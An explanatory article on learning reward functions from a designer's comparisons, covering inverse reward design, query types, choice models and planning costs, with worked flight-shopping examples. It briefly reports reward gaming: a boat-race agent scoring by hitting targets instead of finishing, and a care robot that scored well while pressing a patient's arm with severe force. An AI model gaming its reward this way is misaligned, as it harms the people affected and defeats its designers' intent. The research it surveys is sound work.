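# Learning a reward function by asking its designer to compare candidates, and the cost of planning for every candidate

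## Why a reward function written by hand leaves the designer's wishes uncertain

A reward function assigns a number to each situation an artificial agent can meet, with higher numbers for better situations. An agent that plans ahead or learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) chooses its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time. People usually write the function by hand, and they often get it wrong, so that it produces good behaviour where they tested it but bad behaviour somewhere else.

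One remedy is to treat the right reward function as unknown and ask the designer, who knows at least implicitly what the agent should do, to make a series of comparisons. A typical question is which of two candidate reward functions leads to better behaviour. A program uses the answers to work out which functions could still be the right one. This takes a lot of computation, because a computer has to find the behaviour each candidate leads to before anyone can compare them.

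The true reward function is the one that correctly scores behaviour by the designer's wishes, and nobody observes it directly. A proxy reward function is one that the designer writes or picks because it gives good behaviour in the training environment, where the designer builds and tests the agent. Designers commonly find a proxy by trial and error, as did all eight autonomous-driving teams that described their process for *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). Language models can now do this writing, testing and revising too, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several systems that use them this way.

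### States, policies and planning

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process, whose main parts are a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule and a reward function. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. The version in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) also includes a discount factor, which can make distant rewards count for less than near ones. Without its reward function, a Markov decision process describes only the environment, which is how the world responds to the agent.

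A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each state. One run of a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states the agent visits and actions it takes. Two runs can differ by chance, so the value of a policy is the total reward the agent collects on average when following it.

Planning means computing an optimal or near-optimal policy for a given reward function. Value iteration, a standard exact algorithm, starts with an arbitrary estimate of how much reward the agent can still collect from each state. In each sweep, it updates every state's estimate to the highest sum, over the available actions, of the immediate reward and the discounted estimate for the next state. It repeats these sweeps until the estimates converge, and the optimal policy takes the action with the highest sum in each state. The number of states to update grows exponentially with the number of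 variables that describe a state, so six variables with ten possible values each make a million states.

Reinforcement learning avoids the full sweep and needs no transition rule in advance. However, Gammelli and colleagues note that the common methods often need many interactions with the environment, and that the resulting policy works only for the reward function used in training. A new reward function therefore generally requires new training.

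### Linear rewards and feature counts

Much of the work on learning rewards from people assumes that the designer cares about a list of measurable features, such as price, distance or collisions. The feature counts of a policy are the expected totals of each feature when the agent follows it. A linear reward function gives each feature a weight, and the value of a policy is then the weighted sum of its feature counts:

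value = (weight 1 × count 1) + (weight 2 × count 2) + …

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a park, and its reward depends on two features, the number of steps it takes and the number of steps on grass. One policy keeps to the path and takes 11 steps, none on grass. Another heads for a gate that is open half the time. If the gate is open, the robot takes 6 steps, 4 of them on grass; if not, it turns back and takes 14, none on grass. This policy's feature counts are the averages, 10 steps and 2 on grass. With a weight of −1 on each feature, the path policy scores −11 and beats the gate policy, which scores −12. If the designer minds grass less and sets its weight to −0.25, the path policy still scores −11, but the gate policy scores −10.5 and is now better. The feature counts don't depend on the weights, so once a program has them for a policy, it can score that policy under any other weights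 with a little arithmetic. Finding the best policy for the new weights generally requires planning again.

### A flight agent that passes its test

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a toy example of an agent that buys plane tickets. Its designer, Alice, wants cheap flights, but she would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stop and 3 dollars to avoid a night flight. Her first reward function has only a weight of −1 on price, and the agent picks a 6-dollar flight. Alice sees that a 7-dollar flight is better because it is nonstop, so she adds a weight of −5 on stops. The agent then picks the 7-dollar flight, which is the best one for her, and she considers the job done without noticing that night flights carry no penalty.

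The table shows the worked example. The prices and Alice's tastes come from Mindermann and colleagues. The values for stops and night legs are one possible set consistent with those prices and tastes.

| Flight | Stops | Night leg | Score, price only | Score, price and stops | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 dollars | 1 | yes | −6 | −11 | −14 |
| 7 dollars | 0 | yes | −7 | −7 | −10 |
| 8 dollars | 1 | no | −8 | −13 | −13 |

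Alice's second proxy and her true reward function rank the same ticket first but order the other two differently. The agent buys only one ticket, so its choice doesn't show her the difference.

Suppose that next time the agent finds two nonstop flights, one at night for 6 dollars and one by day for 8. The proxy scores them −6 and −8, and the agent buys the night flight. By Alice's true reward function the scores are −9 and −8, so the purchase leaves her a dollar worse off than she could have been. This loss is the regret:

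regret = true value of the best policy for the true reward function − true value of the policy the agent follows

Both terms use the true reward function and refer to the same environment. Regret is never negative, and it is zero whenever the agent behaves as well as it could have, even if its proxy is wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) calls a reward function misspecified if optimizing it yields less true value than optimizing the true function would, which means its regret is positive. Since regret depends on the environment, Alice's proxy is sound in the training environment and misspecified in the next one. Because good behaviour in training is weak evidence that a proxy will work elsewhere, Mindermann and colleagues judge their method by its regret in 100 randomly generated test environments,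 all with the same true reward function.

Besides forgetting a feature, a designer can make the mistake of rewarding something that usually accompanies success but can also occur without it. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes an agent in a boat race that earned the most reward by hitting targets along the track instead of heading for the finish. More recent systems fail in the same way. In a simulated care task from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark's reward function, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

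### The written function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the proxy as evidence, from one particular environment, about what the designer wants, rather than as a definition of it. The central assumption is that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to truly good behaviour in the training environment. A formula makes the probability of choosing a proxy rise with the true value of that behaviour. The method starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible true reward functions, and uses the formula to update it given the proxy and the training environment, which produces the posterior. Two reward functions that would have produced the same training behaviour gain equal support from the proxy, even if the designer wrote down one of them.

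The main example in "Inverse Reward Design" is a robot that has to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The designer does not think of lava, which covers 5% of the map where the robot is then used. In the simplest version, the robot has a sensor reading for lava, so the proxy (the reward function the designer writes) includes a weight for it. That weight is arbitrary because the training map has no lava, so every value leads to the same behaviour there. A robot that takes the proxy literally drives straight through the lava. With inverse reward design, the posterior over the lava weight stays wide, and the robot can plan cautiously. It samples possible reward functions from the posterior and looks for a route that does well even under the least favourable of them, which leads it round the lava.

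A second version is modeled on the boat race. Two sensors identify the terrain correctly in training, but on the new map one sensor registers some lava cells as the target and the other registers them as grass. The cautious robot heads for a target on which both sensors agree. The hardest version has no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements whose typical values depend on the terrain. Inverse reward design still reduced the share of runs that touched lava. Every method did worse when the designer's proxy relied on a classifier trained to sort terrain into dirt, grass and target, because such a classifier can mistake lava for the target. These experiments used small grid maps and proxies that the experimenters generated themselves, so the results support the inference but don't show whether real designers err in the way the formula assumes.

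Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that caution also has a drawback, because a robot that avoids whatever its designer never considered will avoid a pot of gold as readily as lava. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to further progress.

### What one proxy cannot reveal

Alice's case shows why questions are needed even when the training environment contains every relevant feature. Let n be the number of dollars she would pay to avoid a night flight, and suppose that everything else about her wishes is known. In the training environment, the three flights then score −11 − n, −7 − n and −13. The 7-dollar flight scores highest for every n below 6, including negative values, which mean that Alice would pay extra to fly at night. Her proxy therefore shows only that n is below 6. Writing another proxy for the same three flights would not help, because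 any proxy that works in that environment picks the same flight.

The next purchase depends on whether n is above or below 2, the point at which an 8-dollar day flight becomes better than a 6-dollar night flight. The two losing flights in the training environment change places at the same point, so if Alice said which of those two she preferred, the agent would know which ticket to buy next time. But she never has to say this to find a function that picks the winner. Mindermann and colleagues note that we can learn from the proxy that the nonstop flight is optimal, but even a human who knew only that Alice dislikes stops would struggle to guess her view of night flights.

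The difficulty is general. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit the same data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. Some of this ambiguity is harmless; for example, doubling all of Alice's weights changes no purchase anywhere. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that it can matter when the data depend only on each action's average reward, and not on how that reward is divided among the states that might follow. Two reward functions can then be indistinguishable in training and yet differ by any amount wherever actions have different consequences in the new environment.

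One response is to show the designer more environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the designer write a separate proxy for each training environment and combines the proxies into one estimate. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the program propose the next environment, choosing one where the designer's revision should be most informative. Mindermann and colleagues instead stay in one environment and ask about behaviour that is not the best available there. This resolves the uncertainty about Alice's night flights but not about lava, because comparing behaviour on a map without lava gives no information about the lava weight, as they acknowledge.

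### Answers and policies

The designer has to answer the questions with the same limited attention that led them to overlook the night flights. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a similar lapse in people who teach robots by demonstration: someone showing a robot how to carry a knife across a kitchen may keep the knife well away from the stove but not consistently away from people. Comparing candidates takes less work than writing a complete reward function, but the designer still has to notice how the candidates differ and judge the difference correctly.

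To interpret the designer's choice of a proxy, inverse reward design must work out how good the behaviour would have been under each alternative, which means solving a planning problem to find a policy for each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this the bottleneck of their method, and Ratner and colleagues find the exact sum over alternatives intractable unless the set is small and finite. The method of He and Dragan has to plan for every sampled reward function in every environment it considers proposing, and repeat this at each step. They managed this in a simplified driving simulator by solving the problems in large batches, but they regard plain reinforcement learning inside such a loop as intractable.

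*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives an example of how much training is needed when each policy comes from reinforcement learning. In one round of Eureka, a system in which a language model writes reward code, the model produced eight reward functions for teaching a robot arm to press a button. All eight passed the preliminary checks, and each then required a million simulated steps of training. The best policy succeeded in 89% of attempts, and the worst in none.

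## The kinds of comparison a designer can be asked to make

To buy the right ticket for Alice next time, the agent needs to know whether n, the number of dollars she would pay to avoid a night flight, is above 2. To find out, a program can give her a query, a single question with a defined set of possible answers. Researchers have built queries from complete reward functions, single weights, trajectories, policies and gambles. These forms differ in what the designer has to know, and some require a lot of planning before the program can ask the question.

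### Complete reward functions

In a discrete query, the designer sees a small set of complete reward functions and picks the one that leads to the best behaviour in the training environment, judged by her true wishes. With two options, this is a pairwise comparison. In flight shopping, the query could be, "Should your agent subtract 1 point per dollar, or 1 point per dollar and 3 more for a night flight?" Neither function penalises stops, so the agent won't buy the 7-dollar nonstop flight under either. It buys the 6-dollar night flight under the first and the 8-dollar day flight under the second, each with one stop. Alice picks the second function, so n is above 2.

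Alice can answer without thinking about weights if she sees which flight each function leads to and knows which flight she prefers. This may be difficult in larger tasks. Mindermann and colleagues point out that two reward functions can lead to very different kinds of bad behaviour, which makes it hard to say which is worse. If the weights differ on many features, some differences will favour one function and some the other.

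### A few weights at a time

In a feature query, the program fixes most of the weights and the designer sets the rest. The possible answers are all the reward functions that have those fixed weights. Mindermann and colleagues imagine a screen with sliders that show how the agent's behaviour changes as the designer moves them. Alice's query could be "With price at −1 per dollar and stops at 0, where should the slider for night flights go?" The agent buys the 6-dollar night flight if she sets the slider above −2, and the 8-dollar day flight if she sets it below −2.

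The designer has to know which setting gives the best behaviour, which is not always the one that matches her tastes. Suppose the program fixes the price weight at −4 instead. The 2-dollar difference between the flights then counts for 8 points, so Alice has to move the slider below −8 to get the day flight. If she enters −3 because she would pay 3 dollars to avoid a night flight, the agent buys the night flight, and the program wrongly infers that n is below 2. Mindermann and colleagues suggest that designers could set weights directly, without looking at trajectories. That is safe only if the fixed weights are in roughly the right proportion to the designer's wishes, which the program has not yet learned.

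### Trajectories, singly and in groups

In a trajectory query, the designer sees two runs of behaviour and says which is better. In flight shopping a run is a single purchase, so the query is "Would you rather have the 6-dollar night flight or the 8-dollar day flight, each with one stop?" In a longer task the designer must weigh everything that happens in each run, but she doesn't need to know about features or weights. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, also covers queries in which people pick the best of many trajectories, rank them, or answer on a scale. He says an important limitation is that each comparison carries little information, because the program receives one judgement about whole trajectories, whereas a demonstration gives it an action at every step.

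Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Promptable Behaviors*, propose comparing groups of trajectories. The trajectories in each group come from the same reward weights, and the weights differ between the two groups. The program could ask Alice, "Here are the tickets that two agents bought on the same five days. Which agent shops better for you?" She has to work out what the purchases in each group have in common and decide which pattern suits her. The program can then discard the weights that produced the rejected group, along with a region of possible weights around them.

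The researchers tested this on a simulated robot that searches a house for an object. They estimated reward weights for five scenarios, such as finding something at midnight without waking a child. Participants then read a scenario and saw two trajectories, one produced for that scenario and one for another. The win rate is how often they preferred the trajectory produced for the scenario they had read, so guessing would give about 0.5.

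| Type of comparison | Answers collected | Trajectories shown | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single trajectories | 50 | 100 | 0.552 |
| Groups of two | 25 | 100 | 0.650 |
| Groups of five | 10 | 100 | 0.588 |

Hwang and colleagues report a 17.8% improvement for groups of two over single pairs. This is a relative gain; the win rate rose by about 10 percentage points, from a level close to guessing. All three cases required watching the same number of trajectories, so grouping reduced the number of answers but not the amount of viewing. The estimated weights improved more clearly. On a measure where 1 means the same proportions as an expert's weights, the estimates scored 0.358 after 50 single pairs and 0.935 after 25 comparisons of groups of two. With single pairs, it took 500 answers to reach 0.897.

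In theory, larger groups should be more reliable. If the trajectories are suitably matched, groups of five provably keep the chance of a misleading answer to 5% or less. In the experiment, groups of five did worse than groups of two, but they supplied fewer than half as many answers, so we can't tell from this result which group size is better for the same number of answers.

### Whole policies

In a policy query, the designer says which of two or more complete policies is better. Alice might be asked, "Should your agent always buy the cheapest ticket, or the cheapest day ticket unless it costs over 3 dollars more?" To answer well, she has to know what each policy leads to in every situation the agent may face, and how often those situations arise.

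*Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2017) considers a program that may ask a single multiple-choice question of a designer who answers without error. No question does better on average than the best one that asks the designer to choose among policies. The agent will follow some policy after each possible answer to any question, so the program could offer those policies as the options instead and the agent would do at least as well. The paper also shows that each policy in the best such query is optimal for the average of some subset of the candidate reward functions. An average of reward functions is itself a reward function, so a discrete query could offer the same choice if the program is free to use such averages.

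A policy covering every state is usually too large for a person to judge. Zhang and colleagues therefore show the designer short trajectories that start from the same state, chosen so that the answer predicts as well as possible which policy the designer would have picked. This worked well in their simulations when there were few options. With eight options and ten candidate reward functions, it performed worse relative to the policy query, because it is hard to find eight trajectories from one state that are as informative as eight policies.

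A single trajectory can also misrepresent the policy behind it. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of one policy that produces good and bad runs at random and another that always produces mediocre ones. Comparing a single run from each won't reveal which policy a person prefers. The paper instead represents each policy by a small set of trajectories, each with a probability, chosen so that their probability-weighted average feature totals equal the policy's feature counts. The set needs at most one more trajectory than there are features. For the delivery robot that tries the gate in the park, two are enough: a 50% chance of 6 steps with 4 on grass, and a 50% chance of 14 steps with none on grass.

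Shao and colleagues illustrate such a question with a trip to the airport. The road takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and 3 hours when there is an accident, while the subway always takes an hour. The road averages 54 minutes, so a reward function that counts only minutes ranks it first. A traveller may still choose the subway to avoid missing her plane, and a program that assumes she cares only about average travel time would then draw the wrong conclusion from her choice. The program would need another feature, such as missed planes.

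### Gambles, and the difference between reward and value

A bound query asks the designer whether the reward for a particular action in a particular state is at least b. Methods that minimise worst-case regret have used such queries to narrow down the possible rewards. Since people find it hard to put a number on an outcome, the program can turn the question into a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble. Wang and Boutilier study this kind of question, called a standard gamble, for automated decision aids.

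The method uses a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. A gamble that gives the best outcome with probability b, and otherwise the worst, is worth b on this scale. A designer who prefers a sure outcome to this gamble therefore values that outcome at b or more. For Alice, the query could read, "Would you rather have the 8-dollar flight for certain, or a 20% chance of the 7-dollar flight and otherwise the 6-dollar one?" Her true scores for the 8-, 7- and 6-dollar flights are −13, −10 and −14. The gamble is worth −13.2 on average, so she takes the sure flight. If the chance of the 7-dollar flight rises to 30%, the gamble is worth −12.8 and she prefers it.

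On the scale from 0 to 1, the 8-dollar flight has a value of (n − 2)/4. Alice's two answers put this value between 0.2 and 0.3, so n is between 2.8 and 3.2. The discrete query showed only that n was above 2. The extra precision comes from asking how strongly Alice prefers one flight to another, and her answers provide it only if she weighs probabilities consistently.

Bound queries can also lead a designer to confuse reward with value. The reward is what the agent earns at one step, and the value also includes what it can expect to earn afterwards. The two are the same in flight shopping, where the agent acts only once, but they can be very different in a longer task. When the delivery robot reaches a gate that happens to be open, it loses 1 point for that step, as it does for any other, but the designer is pleased because the robot will soon be across the park. If she says that this step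 deserves a high reward, the program may learn to reward the robot for being at the gate, and the robot could then stay there instead of making the delivery.

Comparisons of complete trajectories or policies avoid this confusion, because they include everything that follows from each step. So do discrete queries and feature queries, as long as the designer judges the resulting behaviour through to the end. Comparisons of short trajectories don't avoid it, because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a designer may prefer a short run that is heading for a reward beyond its last step. They therefore assume that she picks the run most similar to what she would do herself, rather than the one that has earned the most reward.

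The confusion can also return in feature queries if the designer sets a weight by intuition, since she may penalise something only because of what it leads to. Shi and Knox (2026) try to prevent this in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* by having the designer ask why each objective matters when she chooses the features. In their driving example, people want to avoid traffic and construction to save time, so trip duration becomes the feature.

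### Why compare reward functions at all?

Mindermann and colleagues build their queries from reward functions, although the premise of inverse reward design, that people are much better at judging behaviour than at writing reward functions, seems to favour trajectory queries. They argue that good questions are easier to find among reward functions because there are usually far fewer of them than trajectories and they have more structure. They also argue that a feature query can cover hundreds of reward functions at once, and that the trajectories a designer sees are easier to understand because each is optimal for some reward function.

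Whether there are fewer reward functions than trajectories depends on the task. In Mindermann and colleagues' navigation task, the agent takes 20 steps on a grid and can move in four directions, which allows up to about a trillion sequences of moves, while a linear reward function has only 20 weights. Their flight-shopping task has only 100 possible trajectories, one for each flight, but a million candidate reward functions. Many of those candidates lead to the same behaviour. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) points out that a question that only helps to tell such candidates apart may be wasted if the goal is to find the best trajectory. Because of this overlap, Mindermann and colleagues build discrete queries from just 100 randomly drawn reward functions, which should still cover most of the possible behaviours. The program still has to plan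 for each of the 100, whereas a trajectory query can use runs that the agent has already produced.

The structure comes from the features, which are often made by hand. If the designer forgets a feature, no query can offer a reward function that penalises it, although she might notice the problem when watching a trajectory. Mindermann and colleagues show that the queries can at least be simpler than the reward function the program learns. In one experiment, all the queries used linear reward functions, while the true one also depended on hundreds of products of features. Their method worked well when the program allowed for these products, but when it assumed a linear true function, it assigned high probability to the wrong answer and regret stayed high. This flexibility doesn't help with a feature nobody listed. It also doesn't help with lava if the training map has none, but trajectories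 recorded on that map have the same limitation.

A slider can offer hundreds of reward functions, but the designer's answer doesn't necessarily distinguish between that many. The program learns only from behaviour, and Alice's slider produces just two behaviours, so she is choosing between two flights however many settings it has. In the experiments, the program considered only 9 functions per query when there was one free weight, 25 when there were two and 27 when there were three, and finer steps brought little benefit. In a longer task, a slider may pass through many different behaviours, but then the designer has to look at them. Mindermann and colleagues say that this would not overwhelm her, but they tested only simulated designers.

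Purposeful behaviour is plausibly easier to follow than random behaviour, but trajectory queries can have this advantage too. Zhang and colleagues take their trajectories from policies optimal for candidate reward functions, and Hwang and colleagues take theirs from a policy trained to follow whatever weights it receives. Behaviour that is optimal for a strange reward function can also look strange, for example when the agent ignores stops.

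Mindermann and colleagues fixed the remaining weights in feature queries so that a designer could always answer by looking at trajectories. A designer who does this is in effect answering a trajectory query. Working with reward functions may still help the program find a good question, but it saves her little effort unless she can judge the weights directly. How much it helps the program is also unclear, because Mindermann and colleagues compared their queries with random ones and ordinary inverse reward design, and left the comparison with trajectory methods to future work.

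### Trajectories invented for the question

The trajectories in a query can be made up instead of taken from the training environment. Shi and Knox write down feature totals for two imaginary runs and ask which one the designer prefers. They choose each pair so that either answer rules out about half of the remaining possible weights. If earlier answers have put n between 2 and 6, the program can invent a nonstop night flight for 5 dollars and a nonstop day flight for 9. Alice takes the night flight, so n must be below 4. The program doesn't have to plan to ask this, and it could ask about lava in the same way even if the training map has none.

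*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, by Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, describes a program that asks about imaginary trajectories. The program first trains a model on recorded behaviour to predict how the environment responds to actions. It then uses this model to compose trajectories that should be informative, for instance because several learned versions of the reward function disagree about them. Because the trajectories are imaginary, the program can ask about dangerous states without sending the agent into them. In the experiments, a simulated user labelled each step as good, neutral or unsafe, but the paper notes that comparisons would also work. In a navigation task, the resulting agent never entered an unsafe state, while agents trained with earlier methods failed 75% of the time.

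They use the trolley problem, in which a driver can divert a train from one track to another, to explain why the program needs to invent cases. Suppose that in every training case, either one track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it than the other. Someone who wants to minimise deaths and someone who objects to diverting the train towards anyone would always make the same choice. To tell them apart, the program has to invent a case with some people on the other track and more on the current one.

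The program may generate trajectories that could never happen. Reddy and colleagues therefore score each trajectory partly on how likely it is under their model of the environment. Without this term, the trajectories can be incomprehensible to the user and unlikely to occur. If the term counts for too much, the program no longer finds interesting cases. Shao and colleagues require every trajectory in their weighted sets to be one the policy could produce. Otherwise, they note, a set might include a trajectory in which a commuter is in Manhattan one moment and New Orleans the next.

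Shi and Knox do not check whether any agent could achieve the totals they invent. For a self-driving car, their method might offer a trip across a city in two minutes without any hard acceleration. If the designer's wishes really are a weighted sum of the features and she answers accordingly, this does no harm in principle, because an impossible pair reveals as much about her weights as a possible one. But people may have no clear opinion about situations so far from their experience. Shi and Knox acknowledge this for non-experts and suggest rounding the numbers or moving the trajectories closer to familiar ones. If the designer's wishes are not linear in the features, her preference between two impossible trips may be a poor guide to her preference between real ones. Even a correct answer won't improve the agent's behaviour if it concerns a trade-off that the agent never faces.

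## What one answer reveals about the true reward function

Alice picked the reward function that leads to the 8-dollar day flight over the one that leads to the 6-dollar night flight. Suppose she would pay up to n dollars to avoid a night flight. If she never makes mistakes, n must be above 2. But she may have misread the screen, or hardly cared which flight she got. Most programs that learn from comparisons therefore treat an answer as evidence that makes some possible true reward functions more probable and others less.

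### The choice formula

To weigh this evidence, a program needs a choice model, which gives the probability of each answer for every possible true reward function. Mindermann and colleagues take theirs from inverse reward design and apply it to the options in a single query:

probability of picking w = exp(β × V(w)) / (sum of exp(β × V(w′)) over all options w′)

The symbol w stands for one of the candidate reward functions on offer. An agent that plans with w in the training environment ends up with some policy, and V(w) is the reward this policy earns on average according to the true reward function. The exponential function, exp, makes every term positive and gives better options more weight. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two options, only the difference in value matters:

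probability of picking w over w′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (V(w) − V(w′))))

The parameter β measures how reliably the designer picks the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best. For any β in between, she often confuses options of nearly equal value but rarely picks one that is much worse. Real people may not err in this pattern.

The program works out V(w) under each possible true reward function in turn, which is cheap once it has found the policies. It then applies Bayes' rule:

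probability of r after the answer ∝ probability of r before the answer × probability of the answer if r is the true function

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The program computes the right-hand side for every possible true reward function r and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior. After the next answer, it repeats the step, starting from this posterior. As Bıyık notes, this assumes that each answer depends only on the current query and the true reward function, not on the designer's earlier answers.

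### A worked example

In this invented example, the program knows that Alice's weights are −1 per dollar and −5 per stop, and that n is equally likely to be 3 or 0. If n is 3, the night flight scores −6 − 5 − 3 = −14 and the day flight scores −8 − 5 = −13. With β at 0.5, she picks the day flight with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or 0.62. If n is 0, the scores are −11 and −13, and she picks the day flight with probability 0.27.

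She picks the day flight. The probability that n is 3 rises from 0.5 to

(0.5 × 0.62) / (0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.27) ≈ 0.70

The table repeats the calculation for a more reliable designer and for one who never errs.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 2 | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that she picks the day flight if n is 3 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Chance that she picks the day flight if n is 0 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0 |
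| Probability that n is 3 after she picks the day flight | 0.70 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Probability that n is 3 after she picks the night flight | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0 |

The penalty for stops doesn't affect any of these numbers, because both flights have one stop and the −5 in each score cancels out. An answer gives information only about features that differ between the options.

The same click can leave the program's estimate fairly uncertain or almost certain, depending on the assumed β. Mindermann and colleagues used 0.5 both to simulate the designer's answers and to interpret them, so the program's assumption about her reliability was exactly right. They warn that too low a value is inefficient and that too high a value can lead to overfitting, which here means drawing firm conclusions from the designer's mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give β a more concrete meaning in one of their approximations,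 where a proxy counts as β demonstrations of the behaviour it leads to.

How reliably a designer answers at a given β depends on the units of the reward. With β = 0.5, Alice picks the better of two flights only 62% of the time if they differ by one dollar. Mindermann and colleagues' flight task has 20 features with weights between −9 and 9, so the scores of two random flights typically differ by tens of points. With a gap of just 10 points, the designer picks the better flight more than 99% of the time. Their simulated designer is therefore much more reliable than Alice in this example, although both have the same β.

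*Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2019) criticises earlier choice models because the designer's accuracy in those models depends on the scale of the features. The paper's own model can also use a fixed accuracy for all pairs. If that accuracy is 0.8, Alice's answer raises the probability that n is 3 from 0.5 to 0.8, whatever units the program uses for prices. But she is then as likely to get a 100-dollar difference wrong as a one-dollar difference.

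### Half-spaces, and the damage from one mistake

If the designer never errs, an answer has a simple geometric meaning, which Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, set out for linear reward functions. Suppose she picks option P over option Q. For each feature, the program subtracts Q's count from P's and multiplies the difference by the feature's weight. The sum of these products must be zero or more. Alice's day flight costs 2 dollars more than the night flight, has as many stops and has one night leg fewer, so her choice means that

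2 × (price weight) − 1 × (night weight) ≥ 0

With the price weight at −1, the night weight must be −2 or lower. If each possible set of weights is a point in a space with one axis per feature, the points that satisfy this condition form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. After each answer, the program keeps one half-space and discards the other, so after several answers it is left with the region where all the half-spaces it kept overlap.

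Because the program only removes possibilities, one wrong answer permanently excludes the true value. Suppose n is 3, but Alice clicks the night flight by mistake, so the program keeps only values up to 2. Next it offers her a 6-dollar night flight and a 7-dollar day flight, each with one stop. She correctly takes the day flight, which leaves the values between 1 and 2. Further correct answers can push the estimate towards 2 but never past it.

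The program may not detect the mistake. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) analyses a procedure that always chooses the question that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly. It would not repeat the question of whether n is above 2, because n is 2 or less in every remaining hypothesis. The choice formula makes the mistake easier to correct. With β at 2, the mistake lowers the probability that n is 3 from 0.5 to 0.11, and one correct answer to the same question raises it to 0.86.

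A program that does discard hypotheses can reduce the risk of error by asking each question several times and taking the majority answer. This works best if the designer is already fairly reliable. Asking three times raises the chance of a correct verdict to 0.96 if each answer has a 0.88 chance of being correct, but only to 0.68 if each has a 0.62 chance. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026) shows that enough repeats make all the verdicts correct with high probability, as long as the chance of a correct answer doesn't fall towards one half when the options are nearly equal. Under the choice formula, it does. A mistake between nearly equal options does less harm, though, because the true weights then lie close to the boundary and the program keeps others very similar to them. Nowak finds it more efficient to make hypotheses that disagree with an answer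 less probable by a fixed factor, instead of deleting them.

Repeating a question also fails if the designer gives the same wrong answer every time. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, consider such persistent errors natural when one person gives all the answers. To check whether A beats B, their program asks how each compares with other items that probably lie between them, instead of repeating the question. They tested this on human judgements of how similar 100 sounds are, using a model that placed the sounds in two dimensions. The method asked for about 15% of the possible comparisons, and its rankings contradicted 31% of the human judgements. Rankings taken directly from the two-dimensional model contradicted 23%, so most of the disagreement came from the model or the judgements, not from the missing comparisons.

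Small errors can also grow when a program combines answers. The method in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses a sorted list of options to rule out others without asking about them. Each conclusion rests on a weighted sum of earlier comparisons, so large weights can turn slight errors in the comparisons into a large error in the conclusion. Capping the weights limits the damage, but the program may rule out fewer options in each round.

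### Why small queries reveal more in the end

In ordinary inverse reward design, the designer in effect makes one choice from all the candidates. If she doesn't err, the program learns which candidate leads to the best behaviour, and asking her again would produce the same answer. Comparing pairs can reveal more, as it did with Alice's two losing flights, and with enough pairs the program can rank all the candidates.

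The large choice is more informative at first. Picking one of 100 candidates can narrow the possibilities as much as six or seven yes-or-no answers, while picking one of two narrows them no more than a single yes-or-no answer would. In a test by Mindermann and colleagues with 10,000 candidates and randomly chosen queries, larger queries led to lower regret after the first answer, but small queries overtook the full choice after as few as five answers.

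The full choice had some advantages in this test. The simulated designer chose up to 20 times and sometimes erred, so her mistakes could show which candidates came close to the best, but they would rarely show how the poor ones ranked. She also followed the same formula with 10,000 options as with two, although Mindermann and colleagues expect real people to be more accurate with a small set.

Finding the complete order of the candidates can take many answers. If any order is possible, 100 candidates can be arranged in 100 × 99 × … × 1 ways, a number with 158 digits. A yes-or-no answer isn't guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining orders, so the program may need at least 525 answers (the base-2 logarithm of the number of orders, rounded up).

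The program needs far fewer answers when rewards are linear, because most of these orders can't occur. Suppose only n is unknown, and each of the 100 candidates leads to a different policy. Each policy's value is a linear function of n, and two different straight lines cross at most once. Each of the 4,950 pairs therefore changes order at most once as n increases, so there are at most 4,951 orders. The program can find the right one with 13 answers by repeatedly asking about the pair that changes order near the middle of the remaining range.

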